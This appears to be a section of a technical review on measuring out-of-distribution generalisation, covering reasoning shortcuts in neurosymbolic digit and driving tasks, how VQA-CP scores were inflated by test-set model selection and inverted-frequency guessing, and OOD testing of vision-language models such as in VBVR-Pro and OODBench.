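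The suite scores labels and concepts separately. Label F1 measures the final answers. Concept F1 measures the network's intermediate predictions against the true concepts, which researchers keep for evaluation even when the model does not train on them. The third measure, concept collapse, is

$$\mathrm{Cls}=1-\frac{p}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of different concept values in the test data and $p$ is the number of different values that the network predicts. If a network uses only four of five digits, as with both shortcuts in the MNAdd-Half example, its collapse is 0.2. Collapse can't identify every shortcut. A network that reads each 3 as a 4 and each 4 as a 3 still uses all the digits, so its collapse is 0.

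Andolfi and Giunchiglia trained DeepProbLog on MNAdd-EvenOdd. DeepProbLog computes the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that imply it. With only the digits' sums as labels, it identified 8% of the digits correctly, which is no better than guessing, and had a concept F1 of 0.04.

The training set contains only some of the possible even pairs and odd pairs, and *rsbench* counts 49 shortcuts. In one of them, the network reads the digits 0 to 9 as 5, 5, 7, 7, 9, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5. It reads 0 and 6 as 5 and 1, which still add up to 6, and 2 and 8 as 7 and 3, which still add up to 10. The error shows up on pairs of one even and one odd digit. For example, the network reads 0 and 1 as two fives and gives their sum as 10 instead of 1.

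Other shortcuts use fewer digits. Suppose a network reads 0 and 5 as 2, reads 1, 2, 6 and 7 as 4, and reads 3, 4, 8 and 9 as 6. It gets the correct sum for 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 8, 1 + 5, 3 + 7 and 3 + 9, but misreads every digit. It uses three of the ten digits, so its collapse is 0.7. DeepProbLog's average collapse was 0.67, so it probably learned a similar shortcut in many of the runs.

### Changing the traffic rules

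The OOD split of MNAdd-EvenOdd has new combinations of digits but keeps the same rule. SDD-OIA instead changes the rules. Its ID task has 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether there is a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle, and four actions: going forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. In the ID task, a red light means that the vehicle must stop. The OOD split keeps the same concepts but allows the vehicle to cross a red light in an emergency.

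In the earlier shifts, the right answer for each image stayed the same. In this one, the rules change and the right answer can change from "stop" to "go", so the test is fair only if the model receives the new rules. Developers can easily update a two-stage model by replacing its rules without changing the network. But if the new rules allow the car to pass red lights, a car that confuses pedestrians with red lights may drive on when there is a pedestrian in the road.

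This suggests that models with worse concepts should lose more accuracy when the rules change, though not always, because the new rules may depend on some concepts more than others.

A simplified version of the task shows how a model with better concepts can lose more performance when the rule changes. Suppose the only concepts are pedestrian and red light, and images are equally likely to show neither, only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. The old rule is to stop for either, and the emergency rule is to stop only for a pedestrian. Concept F1 is the average of the F1 scores for detecting a pedestrian and detecting a red light.

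| What the model does | Concept F1 | Labels correct, old rule | Labels correct, emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies both correctly | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Swaps pedestrians and red lights | 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Calls either one a red light | 0.4 | 100% | 50% |
| Calls either one a pedestrian | 0.4 | 100% | 75% |
| Has no rules and keeps to the old behaviour | – | 100% | 75% |

The model that swaps the two concepts has a higher concept F1 than the one that calls everything a pedestrian, but its OOD score is 25 points lower. The two models in the middle of the table have the same concept F1, but one drives on whenever there is a pedestrian, while the other only makes unnecessary stops at red lights.

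If a model always applies the correct rules, its wrong labels must all come from wrong concepts, and so must any drop in its score when the rules change. But the size of the drop depends on which concepts are wrong and whether the new rules treat them differently, and an average over 21 concepts gives little information about either.

A network that goes directly from the image to the action has no explicit rules, so nobody can give it a new traffic rule without retraining it or changing its input. If it keeps following the old rule, its OOD score measures how often the old and new rules agree. In the simplified task they agree on three images out of four, so this network does better than two of the models that received the new rule. A small drop in such a network's score is therefore not evidence that it has good concepts or can adapt.

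To find which concepts cause a two-stage model's drop, researchers could replace one predicted concept at a time with its true value, apply the emergency rule and measure how much the label score recovers. Kervadec and colleagues similarly gave a model the true list of objects in each photograph.

### Labelling a few concepts

Labelling the concepts in the training images is the obvious remedy for reasoning shortcuts, but developers hoped to avoid that work. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method needs as few as one labelled image per concept. On MNAdd-EvenOdd, that means ten labelled digits, compared with 6,720 training pairs labelled only with their sums.

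The method uses prototypes. A network turns every image into a point in a space with many dimensions, and the prototype $\mathbf c_k$ of a concept $k$ is the average position of its labelled images. If a new image lands at $\mathbf z$, the probability that it shows concept $k$ is

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(-\lVert\mathbf z-\mathbf c_k\rVert^2)}{\sum_j\exp(-\lVert\mathbf z-\mathbf c_j\rVert^2)},$$

so nearer prototypes are more probable. The second stage applies the rules to these probabilities as before, and training adjusts the network to get the labels right.

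Prototypes also change how the network learns from images without concept labels. In an ordinary network, the rules can push an image towards any concept that would give the right label. With prototypes, the push towards a concept depends partly on how probable that concept already is, so nearby prototypes have more influence. Andolfi and Giunchiglia give the example of a dog image with four possible concepts. The training signals for dog, cat, duck and shark are about 2.0, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.0005, whereas in an ordinary network all four would be about 1.0.

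They added prototypes to four systems: DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss, Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) and CCN+. Semantic Loss penalises a network for giving probability to combinations that violate the rules, LTN replaces true and false with degrees of truth, and CCN+ builds the rules into the network's output. Prototypes raised CCN+'s concept F1 on MNAdd-EvenOdd from 0.01 to 0.95. The table shows concept F1 on the same task for the other three systems with different remedies.

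| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstructing the image | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy term | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy term and labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three of the above | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Pretraining on one labelled image per digit | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
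| Prototypes from one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The entropy term rewards the network for spreading its predictions over more concepts. Two of the systems did very well with this term and the labels for every 4 and 9, so prototypes are not the only effective remedy. But prototypes need far fewer labels than this combination, which requires them for thousands of digits, and they were the only remedy that worked for all three systems.

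The pretrained networks had the same labelled digits to start from, plus more than 150 altered copies of them, so their lower scores suggest that the prototypes make a large difference on this task. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's concept F1 was 0.25 with no remedy, 0.91 with pretraining and 0.94 with prototypes, so nearly all of the improvement there came from having a few labelled shapes rather than from the prototypes.

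Leaving some concepts unlabelled reduces the benefit. The method can place a prototype for an unlabelled concept at a random point among the known ones if at least two of the alternatives have labels. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 with one concept unlabelled and to 0.42 with two.

Results on real dashcam images were much weaker. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts in 126 images from BDD-OIA, for a total of 2,646 yes-or-no labels. DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across runs. Its collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the network predicted a wider range of concepts, but it still got most of them wrong.

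One likely reason is that the method's theory assumes that images of the same concept cluster around one prototype. Under this assumption, Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that labelling one image per concept removes as many shortcuts as labelling every image in which the concept appears. The assumption is plausible for handwritten sevens, which look alike, but less plausible for dashcam images with an obstacle on the road, which differ in nearly everything else and often contain several other concepts.

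### Searching among the possible answers

Galván-López and colleagues' method, Soft-PNet, keeps the prototypes but changes how the network learns from the rules. Developers of the earlier systems had to turn each task's rules into a formula that training could optimise. Soft-PNet instead starts from a stored list of concept combinations that satisfy the rules. For two digits that sum to 10, it takes combinations such as (2, 8) and (3, 7) and weights each by how well the images match the prototypes. If the first image looks most like the labelled 3 and the second most like the labelled 7, (3, 7) receives the most weight. Soft-PNet then trains the network towards the weighted average of the combinations.

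They tested it on MNAdd-EvenOdd with ten seeds, using digit pairs that never occur in training, each with one even and one odd digit. One baseline was soft grounding, an older method that searches the possible combinations without any labelled digits. The third column of the table shows how often both digits would be right if their errors were independent, which is calculated rather than measured.

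| Method | Digits correct | Digits correct, squared | Sums correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft grounding | 27.3% | 7.5% | 5.1% |
| Prototypes with Semantic Loss | 85.4% | 72.9% | 73.8% |
| Soft-PNet | 96.4% | 93.0% | 93.0% |

The last two columns show that, on these unseen pairs, a model gets the sum right about as often as it reads both digits correctly, so wrong concepts no longer produce right answers. An OOD split like this can reveal poor concepts even without concept labels for the test images.

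The second row is a re-run of Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method. Its mean concept F1 was 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.20, whereas Andolfi and Giunchiglia reported a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The mixture of even and odd digits should not matter much to a network that reads each digit separately. Galván-López and colleagues attribute the large spread to training runs that ended in a shortcut. If so, one labelled image per digit makes shortcuts less likely but doesn't reliably prevent them.

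New combinations can't expose every shortcut. Galván-López and colleagues also used a task in which the model sees a 4×4 Sudoku board of handwritten digits and decides whether it is valid. Swapping all the 1s and 3s on a valid board leaves it valid. There are 24 ways to match the names 1 to 4 to the four digits, and the 23 wrong ones also give the right label on every board. Soft grounding classified 75.8% of the boards correctly but only 31.8% of the digits. To find such a shortcut, researchers need either concept labels or a test with different rules, such as adding up the digits.

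One labelled image per digit was enough for Soft-PNet to learn which digit was which in this task. It classified 98.6% of the digits and 89.8% of the boards correctly, close to the 98.8% and 91.2% achieved by prototypes with Semantic Loss. It also needed about half the training time per pass through the data. On Kand-Logic, its concept F1 was 0.79, compared with 0.82 for the older method, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds.

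Galván-López and colleagues leave real driving images to later work. Soft-PNet's list of combinations may be harder to build for such images, since it has to represent the possible scenes well even when there are too many to store. Marconato and colleagues review prototypes and other remedies, and still describe effective mitigation without extensive labelling as an open problem.

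## How out-of-distribution scores get inflated

A high OOD score can also come from how researchers develop and select their models. If they know how the test set differs from the training set, they can raise the score without making the model better at the task. The best-documented case is VQA-CP (Visual Question Answering under Changing Priors), a benchmark of questions about photographs. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to catch models that answer from the wording of the question. By 2020, random guessing without the photographs could beat every published method on its yes-or-no questions.

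### How VQA-CP divides its questions

Most of the results below come from VQA-CP v2, the second of two versions of VQA-CP. It reuses the photographs and questions of an ordinary dataset, VQA v2. Agrawal and colleagues pooled that dataset's training and validation questions and grouped them by their first few words and their correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are white, but if the dog is black, the question about it belongs to a different group.

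Each group went entirely into either the training set or the test set. The procedure also ensured that 99% of the words in the test questions occur in training. There are about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. The photographs are of the same kind in both sets, but the most common training answer to a type of question becomes rare in the test. In the first version, for example, the most frequent answer to "what sport" is tennis in training and skiing in the test. *AdaVQA* (2021) reports that for "how many" questions in the same version, "1" and "3" make up about half of the training answers, while "2" and "4" make up about three quarters of the test answers.

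The common training answers don't disappear completely from the test split, because ten people answered each question and sometimes disagreed. A baseline that always gives the most common training answer for the question type scores 8.8% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 32.1% on VQA v2.

Real networks also did much worse on VQA-CP v2. MCB, which won a 2016 competition on visual question answering, scored 59.7% on VQA v2 and 36.3% on VQA-CP v2. These scores come from two models, one trained on each dataset, so the drop is not strictly a generalisation gap. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, nevertheless argues that such drops directly show how much a model relies on shortcuts, since only the pairing of training and test data changes.

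### Three faults in its use

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues examined the methods that researchers had developed for VQA-CP and found three widespread faults.

Most of the methods depended on how the split was built. Many trained a second network that saw only the question, and discouraged the main network from agreeing with it so that the main network would use the photograph. But the distribution of test answers was roughly the inverse of the training distribution, so a network that merely avoided common training answers also gained accuracy.

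Researchers also chose their settings and stopping point by the OOD test score, since VQA-CP has no official validation set.

Finally, the ID and OOD scores came from different models. The training set of VQA-CP v2 contains questions from the validation set of VQA v2, so a model trained on VQA-CP v2 can't be tested fairly on that validation set. Researchers therefore retrained their method on VQA v2 and reported that model's score as the ID score. Teney and colleagues instead held out 8,000 random questions from the VQA-CP training set, so they could measure both scores on the same model.

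### Guessing from inverted frequencies

To show how much these faults matter, they built deliberately useless baselines. One picks answers at random, weighted by how often each occurs in training for that type of question. Another inverts those frequencies, so that rare answers become likely.

Suppose a share $p$ of the training answers to one type of yes-or-no question are "yes", and the test set reverses the shares. The inverted guesser then answers "yes" with probability

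$$\frac{1/p}{1/p+1/(1-p)}=1-p.$$

| Guesser | Expected ID score | Expected OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| Training frequencies | $p^2+(1-p)^2$ | $2p(1-p)$ |
| Inverted frequencies | $2p(1-p)$ | $p^2+(1-p)^2$ |

If 90% of the training answers are "yes", the ordinary guesser scores 82% on the ID test and 18% on the OOD test, and the inverted guesser scores 18% and 82%.

The measured scores show a similar reversal. "Other" questions have answers other than yes, no, or a number. The last two rows are explained below.

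| Model | Yes/no: ID | Yes/no: OOD | Number: ID | Number: OOD | Other: ID | Other: OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 70.10% | 25.87% | 32.79% | 9.27% | 10.55% | 2.57% |
| Random guesses, inverted | 55.36% | 83.25% | 11.12% | 49.30% | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| BUTD | 79.45% | 42.98% | 49.59% | 12.18% | 55.66% | 43.95% |
| BUTD, top answer masked | 44.12% | 82.44% | 25.00% | 27.63% | 20.85% | 22.26% |
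| BUTD, random images, λ = 5 | 70.66% | 75.06% | 43.06% | 24.30% | 53.40% | 45.99% |
| BUTD, random images, λ = 12 | 64.22% | 83.89% | 34.40% | 41.60% | 50.46% | 44.20% |

The best published methods at the time scored 72.8% on the OOD yes-or-no questions and 31.1% on the number questions, so the inverted guesser beat them on both. It fails on the other questions because they have too many possible answers.

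Given a question, a simple classifier can identify which of the three types it is with more than 99% accuracy. A developer could therefore use the inverted guesser for the yes-or-no and number questions and BUTD for the rest. Judging from the scores in the table, this combination would get about 56% of all OOD questions right. The best published method in the comparison scored 52.0%.

Another baseline discards a trained BUTD network's top-ranked answer and uses the next one. This raises the network's OOD yes-or-no score from 42.98% to 82.44%, while its ID score falls from 79.45% to 44.12%. Swapping "yes" and "no" would have raised the OOD score to only about 57%. The rest of the gain is probably because the scoring can give credit for both answers when annotators disagree, and because Teney and colleagues followed the usual practice of reporting each model at the training stage with the best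 OOD test score. A network early in training may have learned little more than which answers are common, so removing its top answer may work well.

### Why retraining hid the loss

The baseline closest to the published methods adds a penalty during training. It pairs each question with a photograph from a different question, and penalises the network for giving the original answer a high probability, since the photograph no longer supports it. The training objective is

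$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{main}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{random image}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{random image}}$ is the probability of the original answer given the wrong photograph, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lowering that probability necessarily raises the probability of other answers. With a large λ, the network may therefore come to favour answers that were rare in training.

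| BUTD | Same model, OOD | Same model, ID | Retrained on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 38.8% | 64.7% | 59.9% |
| λ = 12 | 55.4% | 54.2% | 57.2% |
| Change (points) | +16.6 | −10.5 | −2.7 |

A researcher following the usual practice would have reported a gain of 16.6 points and a loss of 2.7 points, but the model that gained 16.6 points actually lost 10.5.

The reason is that VQA v2 pairs each question with two similar photographs that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common. In the formulas for the two guessers, $p$ is then close to 0.5 and both score about 50%, so inverting the frequencies does no harm. In the actual experiment, the two guessers' yes-or-no scores differed by 1.4 points after retraining on VQA v2 and by 14.7 points on the ID questions of VQA-CP. (Retraining would have exposed the masking trick, which throws away the top answer however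 balanced the data are.)

A model that stops using a shortcut loses the correct answers it got that way on ID data, so a lower ID score is not in itself a sign of cheating. But its ID and OOD scores should become similar. With λ = 12, BUTD scores almost 20 points higher on the OOD yes-or-no questions than on the ID ones, which suggests that it has replaced one bias with its opposite. On the other questions, where guessing hardly works, its OOD score rose by only 0.3 points.

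### Choosing a model without seeing the shift

Neither an in-distribution (ID) nor an out-of-distribution (OOD) validation set is ideal for choosing the penalty weight λ. On an ID set, the penalty only lowers the score, so the best choice appears to be no penalty. An OOD set like GQA-OOD's would show the penalty's benefit but also reveal the distribution shift. A developer who tries ten values of λ on it and keeps the best has in effect measured how strongly the test answers are inverted.

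Si and colleagues measured the effect of this choice on VQA-VS, their benchmark with nine OOD sets. They compared UpDn (BUTD) with a version trained using SSL, a method that also uses mismatched photographs and questions. The scores are averages over the nine sets.

| Models selected on | UpDn | UpDn with SSL | Effect of SSL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD test data | 47.08% | 47.32% | +0.24 |
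| OOD validation data | 46.96% | 47.22% | +0.26 |
| ID validation data | 46.80% | 45.62% | −1.18 |

SSL appears to help slightly if the developer can see OOD data, and to hurt if not. It had improved UpDn by 16 points on VQA-CP v2, where models were selected on the test set. Changing the selection method accounts for little more than a point, so most of the gain must have depended on how VQA-CP was built. Si and colleagues conclude that developers should select models using only ID data, because in real use they would not know the shift in advance.

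Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, tested this on a much larger scale. They trained more than 3,600 models to name two properties of an object, such as its shape and size, and tested them on combinations missing from training. They then measured how far the model chosen by each selection rule fell short of the best test score in the same training run. The average shortfall was 9.26 points for selection on ID validation data and 9.97 points for selection on one held-out combination. A weighted mixture of the two did not beat ID selection, so they selected models on ID data for all their main results.

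This result doesn't show that OOD validation sets are generally useless, because a single held-out combination is a small sample of the shift. The 9-point shortfall is also somewhat exaggerated, since the best score in a training run is partly luck. But it still suggests that selecting checkpoints by ID accuracy can miss ones with much higher OOD accuracy.

Choosing settings on ID data sometimes lowers OOD scores only negligibly. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes six searches for the best settings of models that outline structures in medical images. The researchers chose settings using ID validation data and recorded the OOD scores without using them. In five of the six searches, another setting did better on at least one OOD test set, but most of the differences were tiny. In one of the searches on polyp images, the ID choice also had the best average over the three OOD sets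 (0.757, against 0.744 for the next best, on an overlap score from 0 to 1).

A compromise is to validate on a different shift from the one in the test. If the training data come from several sources, developers can leave out one source at a time and validate on it. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, lists this as one of three standard options, along with ID validation and selection on the test data. It mainly uses ID validation but also reports results from selection on the test data.

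*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) applies a related idea to two collections of altered photographs. It uses results on one collection to decide which measurements of a training run best predict robustness, and then uses those measurements to select models for the other. It also includes the best possible choice, but only as a reference. If $y(r)$ is the difference between training accuracy and OOD accuracy for run $r$, the loss from a selection rule can be written as

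$$\frac{y(\hat r)-y(r^*)}{y(r^-)-y(r^*)},$$

where $\hat r$ is the selected run, $r^*$ the best and $r^-$ the worst. The value is 0 for a perfect choice and 1 for the worst one. The main analysis includes only runs that fit the training data almost perfectly, so a small difference there really does mean a high OOD score.

Validating on a different shift works only if models that do well on one shift tend to do well on the other. For VQA-CP, another set with inverted answers would be too similar to the test set, and a set of blurred photographs would barely measure how much a model relies on the question.

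### Reporting the whole trade-off

Developers can avoid choosing a single λ by reporting the ID and OOD scores for all of them. Teney and colleagues did this for the random-image penalty, using a network trained and tested only on the "other" questions:

| λ | ID score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.14% | 45.96% |
| 1 | 58.19% | 46.60% |
| 2 | 57.52% | 47.85% |
| 4 | 56.89% | 47.95% |
| 8 | 54.93% | 47.01% |
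| 12 | 53.27% | 46.20% |

A mild penalty seems to help. With λ = 2, the network gains 1.9 points on the OOD test and loses 1.6 on the ID test. Both scores fall beyond λ = 4. A developer who looked only at the OOD score across all question types would have chosen λ = 12, because scores on yes-or-no and number questions keep rising as the answers become more inverted.

The curve also makes it easier to compare methods. Unshuffling, an earlier method by Teney and others, scored 53.98% on the ID test and 48.06% on the OOD test. With λ = 10, the random-image penalty has about the same ID score, but its OOD score is 46.72%, about 1.3 points lower. Comparing only the two methods' best OOD scores would have shown a difference of 0.1 points.

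### Whether practice changed

Teney and colleagues recommended changes to how researchers use VQA-CP rather than advising them to abandon it. They suggested testing the same model on both ID and OOD data, holding out 8,000 training questions for the ID score, and focusing on the "other" questions, which are harder to guess. They also asked researchers to tune baselines as carefully as new methods and to check where an improvement comes from. For new benchmarks, they suggested including several kinds and degrees of shift instead of one.

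Ying and colleagues followed most of this advice in 2022. Their four-way layout provided ID data for selection and two test sets for each model, and on their dataset of human-written questions they reported scores only for the "other" questions. Their training method raised the ID score on that dataset from 37.5% to 38.8% and the OOD score from 28.8% to 31.2%. When they replaced the human annotations of important image parts with random ones, the OOD score was 27.5%, so the improvement depended on the content of the annotations. They needed this control because earlier methods of the same kind had worked just as well with random annotations.

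Other papers continued the earlier practices. Si and colleagues reviewed 16 methods published from 2018 to 2021 and found that 14 used the OOD test set for model selection. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) still describes the two versions of VQA-CP as the main benchmarks for bias in this task. *QIRL* (2025) reports scores on VQA-CP v2 alongside scores on VQA v2, and *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) treats the same pair as OOD and ID results and concludes from them that its method improves generalisation.

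A recent example is the method VDB, by Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*. It raises UpDn's score on VQA-CP v2 from 39.8% to 61.9%. The inverted guesser is a useful comparison:

| OOD score on VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 42.7% | 12.2% | 45.8% |
| UpDn with VDB | 89.2% | 52.6% | 50.2% |
| Random guesses, inverted | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% |

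More than half of the test questions are of the "other" type, but they contribute only about 2.4 of the 22 points gained. On the remaining questions, VDB scores three to six points higher than guessing without the photograph. Its yes-or-no score is also higher than the 79.5% that the same kind of network reached on ID questions in the 2020 experiments, which is hard to explain by better use of the photographs alone.

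Zhao and Jiang explain the number questions differently. They argue that networks count by the strength of certain internal signals, that the very common training answer "2" distorts those signals, and that correcting the distortion improves counting. They may be partly right, but VQA-CP results can't confirm it when guessing scores 49.3%. They also compared seven weights for one part of their method by the VQA-CP v2 score. The best weight scored 59.98%, the same as the test score they report for that version of the method, so they appear to have compared the weights on the test set.

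They are more open than most about the ID loss, reporting that UpDn's score on VQA v2 falls from 63.5% to 58.1% and noting that many other papers leave this column blank. But these scores also come from models retrained on balanced data, so the loss on VQA-CP's own ID questions could be larger.

Their highest score, 71.7%, comes from combining VDB with LXMERT. Ying and colleagues had declined to test LXMERT on this kind of data because its pretraining already included questions from the VQA datasets. LXMERT may therefore have already seen some of the OOD test questions.

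## Testing models whose training data is unknown

A designer has to know what is in the training data to build any of the splits described so far. This is rarely possible for large vision-language models, because developers pretrain them on enormous collections of images and text, and many companies publish almost nothing about what these contain. Researchers could tell that LXMERT had trained on VQA questions because its developers listed their sources, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this for GPT-4o.

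Even a complete list of the training data would not fully solve the problem. In the toy task with squares and circles, a triangle is clearly a new class. But Lin and colleagues, who built OODBench, point out that a vision-language model has no fixed list of classes, because it learns from free text, in which categories are open-ended and overlap. A designer could collect extremely rare objects, but could not verify that the model had never been trained on them, and the results would have little bearing on everyday use.

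### Holding out whole tasks

Researchers who fine-tune a pretrained model know what is in the fine-tuning data, so they can define OOD relative to that data alone. The larger mazes in Neuhaus and colleagues' study are OOD in this sense because the fine-tuning data included no mazes of that size, though the pretraining data may have.

*VBVR-Pro* extends this approach to whole tasks. Its 300 tasks are for models that answer by generating images or video, for example by moving an agent through a maze or filling in a Sudoku grid. Each task is a program that can produce any number of puzzles with their solutions. The developers set 50 tasks aside and generated 5,000 training examples for each of the other 250, or 1.25 million in total. The benchmark has five puzzles from each of 100 tasks. The ID split has new puzzles from 50 of the training tasks, and the OOD split has puzzles from the 50 tasks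 set aside.

A separate program scores each task from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit. In one task, an agent has to fetch a key before reaching a door. The program rates the agent's path and multiplies the rating by 0.55 if the agent skips the key. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean the model solved half the puzzles.

| Model | ID tasks | OOD tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, before fine-tuning | 0.157 | 0.207 | −0.050 |
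| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, after fine-tuning | 0.808 | 0.532 | 0.276 |
| FLUX.2-dev, before fine-tuning | 0.108 | 0.206 | −0.098 |
| FLUX.2-dev, after fine-tuning | 0.484 | 0.330 | 0.154 |
| Seedance 2.0 (commercial) | 0.451 | 0.547 | −0.096 |
| Nano Banana Pro (commercial) | 0.480 | 0.648 | −0.168 |

The OOD tasks seem to be easier than the ID tasks. Six of the seven commercial models in the comparison, none of which went through this fine-tuning, score higher on the OOD tasks. Their average is 0.50 on those tasks and 0.39 on the ID tasks. The gap after fine-tuning therefore understates how much better the models do on tasks they have practised. Subtracting the gap that the model had at the start corrects for this:

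$$G_{\text{after}}-G_{\text{before}}=\Delta S_{\text{ID}}-\Delta S_{\text{OOD}},$$

where $\Delta S$ is the gain from fine-tuning. Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, a video model, gained 0.651 on the ID tasks and 0.325 on the OOD tasks, so the corrected gap is 0.326. About half of its gain carried over to tasks it had never practised. Averaged over all nine models that the developers fine-tuned, the gains were 0.401 and 0.179. Still, Nano Banana Pro does better on the OOD tasks than any of the nine, so this fine-tuning is no substitute for whatever its developers did.

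*VBVR-Pro* also looked for signs of memorisation. For some puzzles from other benchmarks, it searched the training set for the nearest neighbours, comparing pictures with two image models and instructions with a text model. The closest pictures looked quite different, although some of the instructions were related. This is modest evidence against memorisation, because the paper shows the search only for selected examples and the search covers only the fine-tuning data.

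They then altered the inputs to a fine-tuned model, SenseNova-U1, which produces images and text in alternation:

| Input | ID tasks | OOD tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.820 | 0.455 |
| Instruction reworded | 0.811 | 0.468 |
| Image flipped or turned upside down, directions in the text adjusted | 0.786 | 0.439 |
| Task removed from the instruction | 0.435 | 0.199 |
| Image removed | 0.077 | 0.051 |

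The model evidently uses the image and doesn't depend on exact wording. The flipped images are a weaker test than they may seem, since the programs already randomize the layouts and a flipped maze is much like any other new maze.

Without a description of the task in the instruction, the model keeps 53% of its ID score and 44% of its OOD score. It may be using a shortcut on the ID tasks, recognising many of them by their appearance. But it never trained on the OOD tasks, so much of the score it keeps probably comes from partial credit and from puzzles whose goal is obvious.

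### Finding unfamiliar items with other models

Holding out tasks doesn't help a researcher who wants to test a finished model such as GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues instead used two older models to find items likely to be unfamiliar. They count an object in a photograph as OOD if it has little to do with the main subject of the scene or appears in an unusual form. They reason that models learn mainly from the main objects in a picture, so they learn less about a cup at the edge of a street scene.

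The two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, score how well a category name $c$ fits an image $x$. Such models learn by picking the right caption for an image from a set that also contains wrong ones. A perfectly trained one would give the score

$$f^*(x,c)=\tau\log\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}+b(x),$$

where $\tau$ is a positive constant and $b(x)$ depends only on the image. As in the keyword formula for VQA-VS, the logarithm is large when the two occur together more often than by chance. A low score suggests that the image contains little evidence of the object.

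Lin and colleagues took photographs of everyday scenes and streets from four datasets whose objects people had already labelled. CLIP or BLIP-2 flags an object if its labelled category scores below 0.05 or lower than another category. Objects that neither model flags can go into the ID set. Objects that only one model flags go into an easier OOD set (OOD-S), and those that both flag go into a harder one (OOD-H). People then checked a sample. The benchmark has about 22,000 OOD-S and 18,000 OOD-H questions. Each object appears in two questions, one asking whether the image contains it and the other whether the image does not, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

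| Model | ID | OOD-S | OOD-H | Gap, ID to OOD-H (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% | 26.8 |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% | 26.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% | 21.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% | 21.6 |

All ten models in the full comparison score more than 20 points lower on OOD-H than on ID, and all except Qwen2.5-VL-7B do worse on OOD-H than on OOD-S. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

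Asking a model to work step by step can change its gap considerably. Gemini's OOD-H accuracy rose to 73.5% and its gap fell to 20.9 points. Llama's gap halved to about 13 points, but only because its ID accuracy fell to 74.5%.

Lin and colleagues also asked harder questions about images with several labelled objects. GPT-4o recognised that an object was present 94.8% of the time on ID data and 76.4% on OOD-H. Its accuracy was 48.3% and 36.0% when counting objects, and 30.8% and 24.4% when counting and comparing two kinds of object. The gap shrinks from 18.5 to 6.5 points as the questions get harder, but the loss as a share of the ID score stays between 19% and 25%. One would expect this if most of the loss came from failing to recognise the objects.

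### Unfamiliar or just hard

Two models' failures determine which items count as OOD, so other models may fail on those items simply because they are hard. To estimate how much this could explain, suppose all the photographs come from one distribution, and half of the objects are clear and half unclear. Every model, including the two used for sorting, recognises 95% of the clear objects and 60% of the unclear ones, and the models' errors are independent among objects of the same clarity.

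A third model would then recognise 85% of the objects that both sorting models recognise, 66% of those that one of them misses and 61% of those that both miss. LLaVA-NeXT actually recognises 85%, 65% and 63%. The pattern in the accuracy table could therefore appear without any distribution shift.

The decision to use two sorting models strengthens the objection. Lin and colleagues tried one to four. The tested models' accuracy was highest with one, dropped with two, and in most cases partly recovered with three. They settled on two because they took the lower accuracy as a sign that the items were closer to what is OOD for large models, but hard items would also lower accuracy. Which models do the sorting matters much less than how many. Replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with two similar models changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points on one of the datasets.

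To answer the objection, Lin and colleagues used an object detector to collect 2,641 conventional hard examples from COCO, one of their four photograph datasets, choosing those where the detector was least confident. They then tested nine models on these examples and on the OOD-H items from the same dataset.

| Model | ID | OOD-H | Detector's hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 89.9% | 74.5% | 56.7% |
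| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 92.7% | 76.6% | 62.2% |
| InternVL2-8B | 92.8% | 65.2% | 85.1% |
| Gemini | 91.9% | 66.8% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 70.5% | 82.5% |

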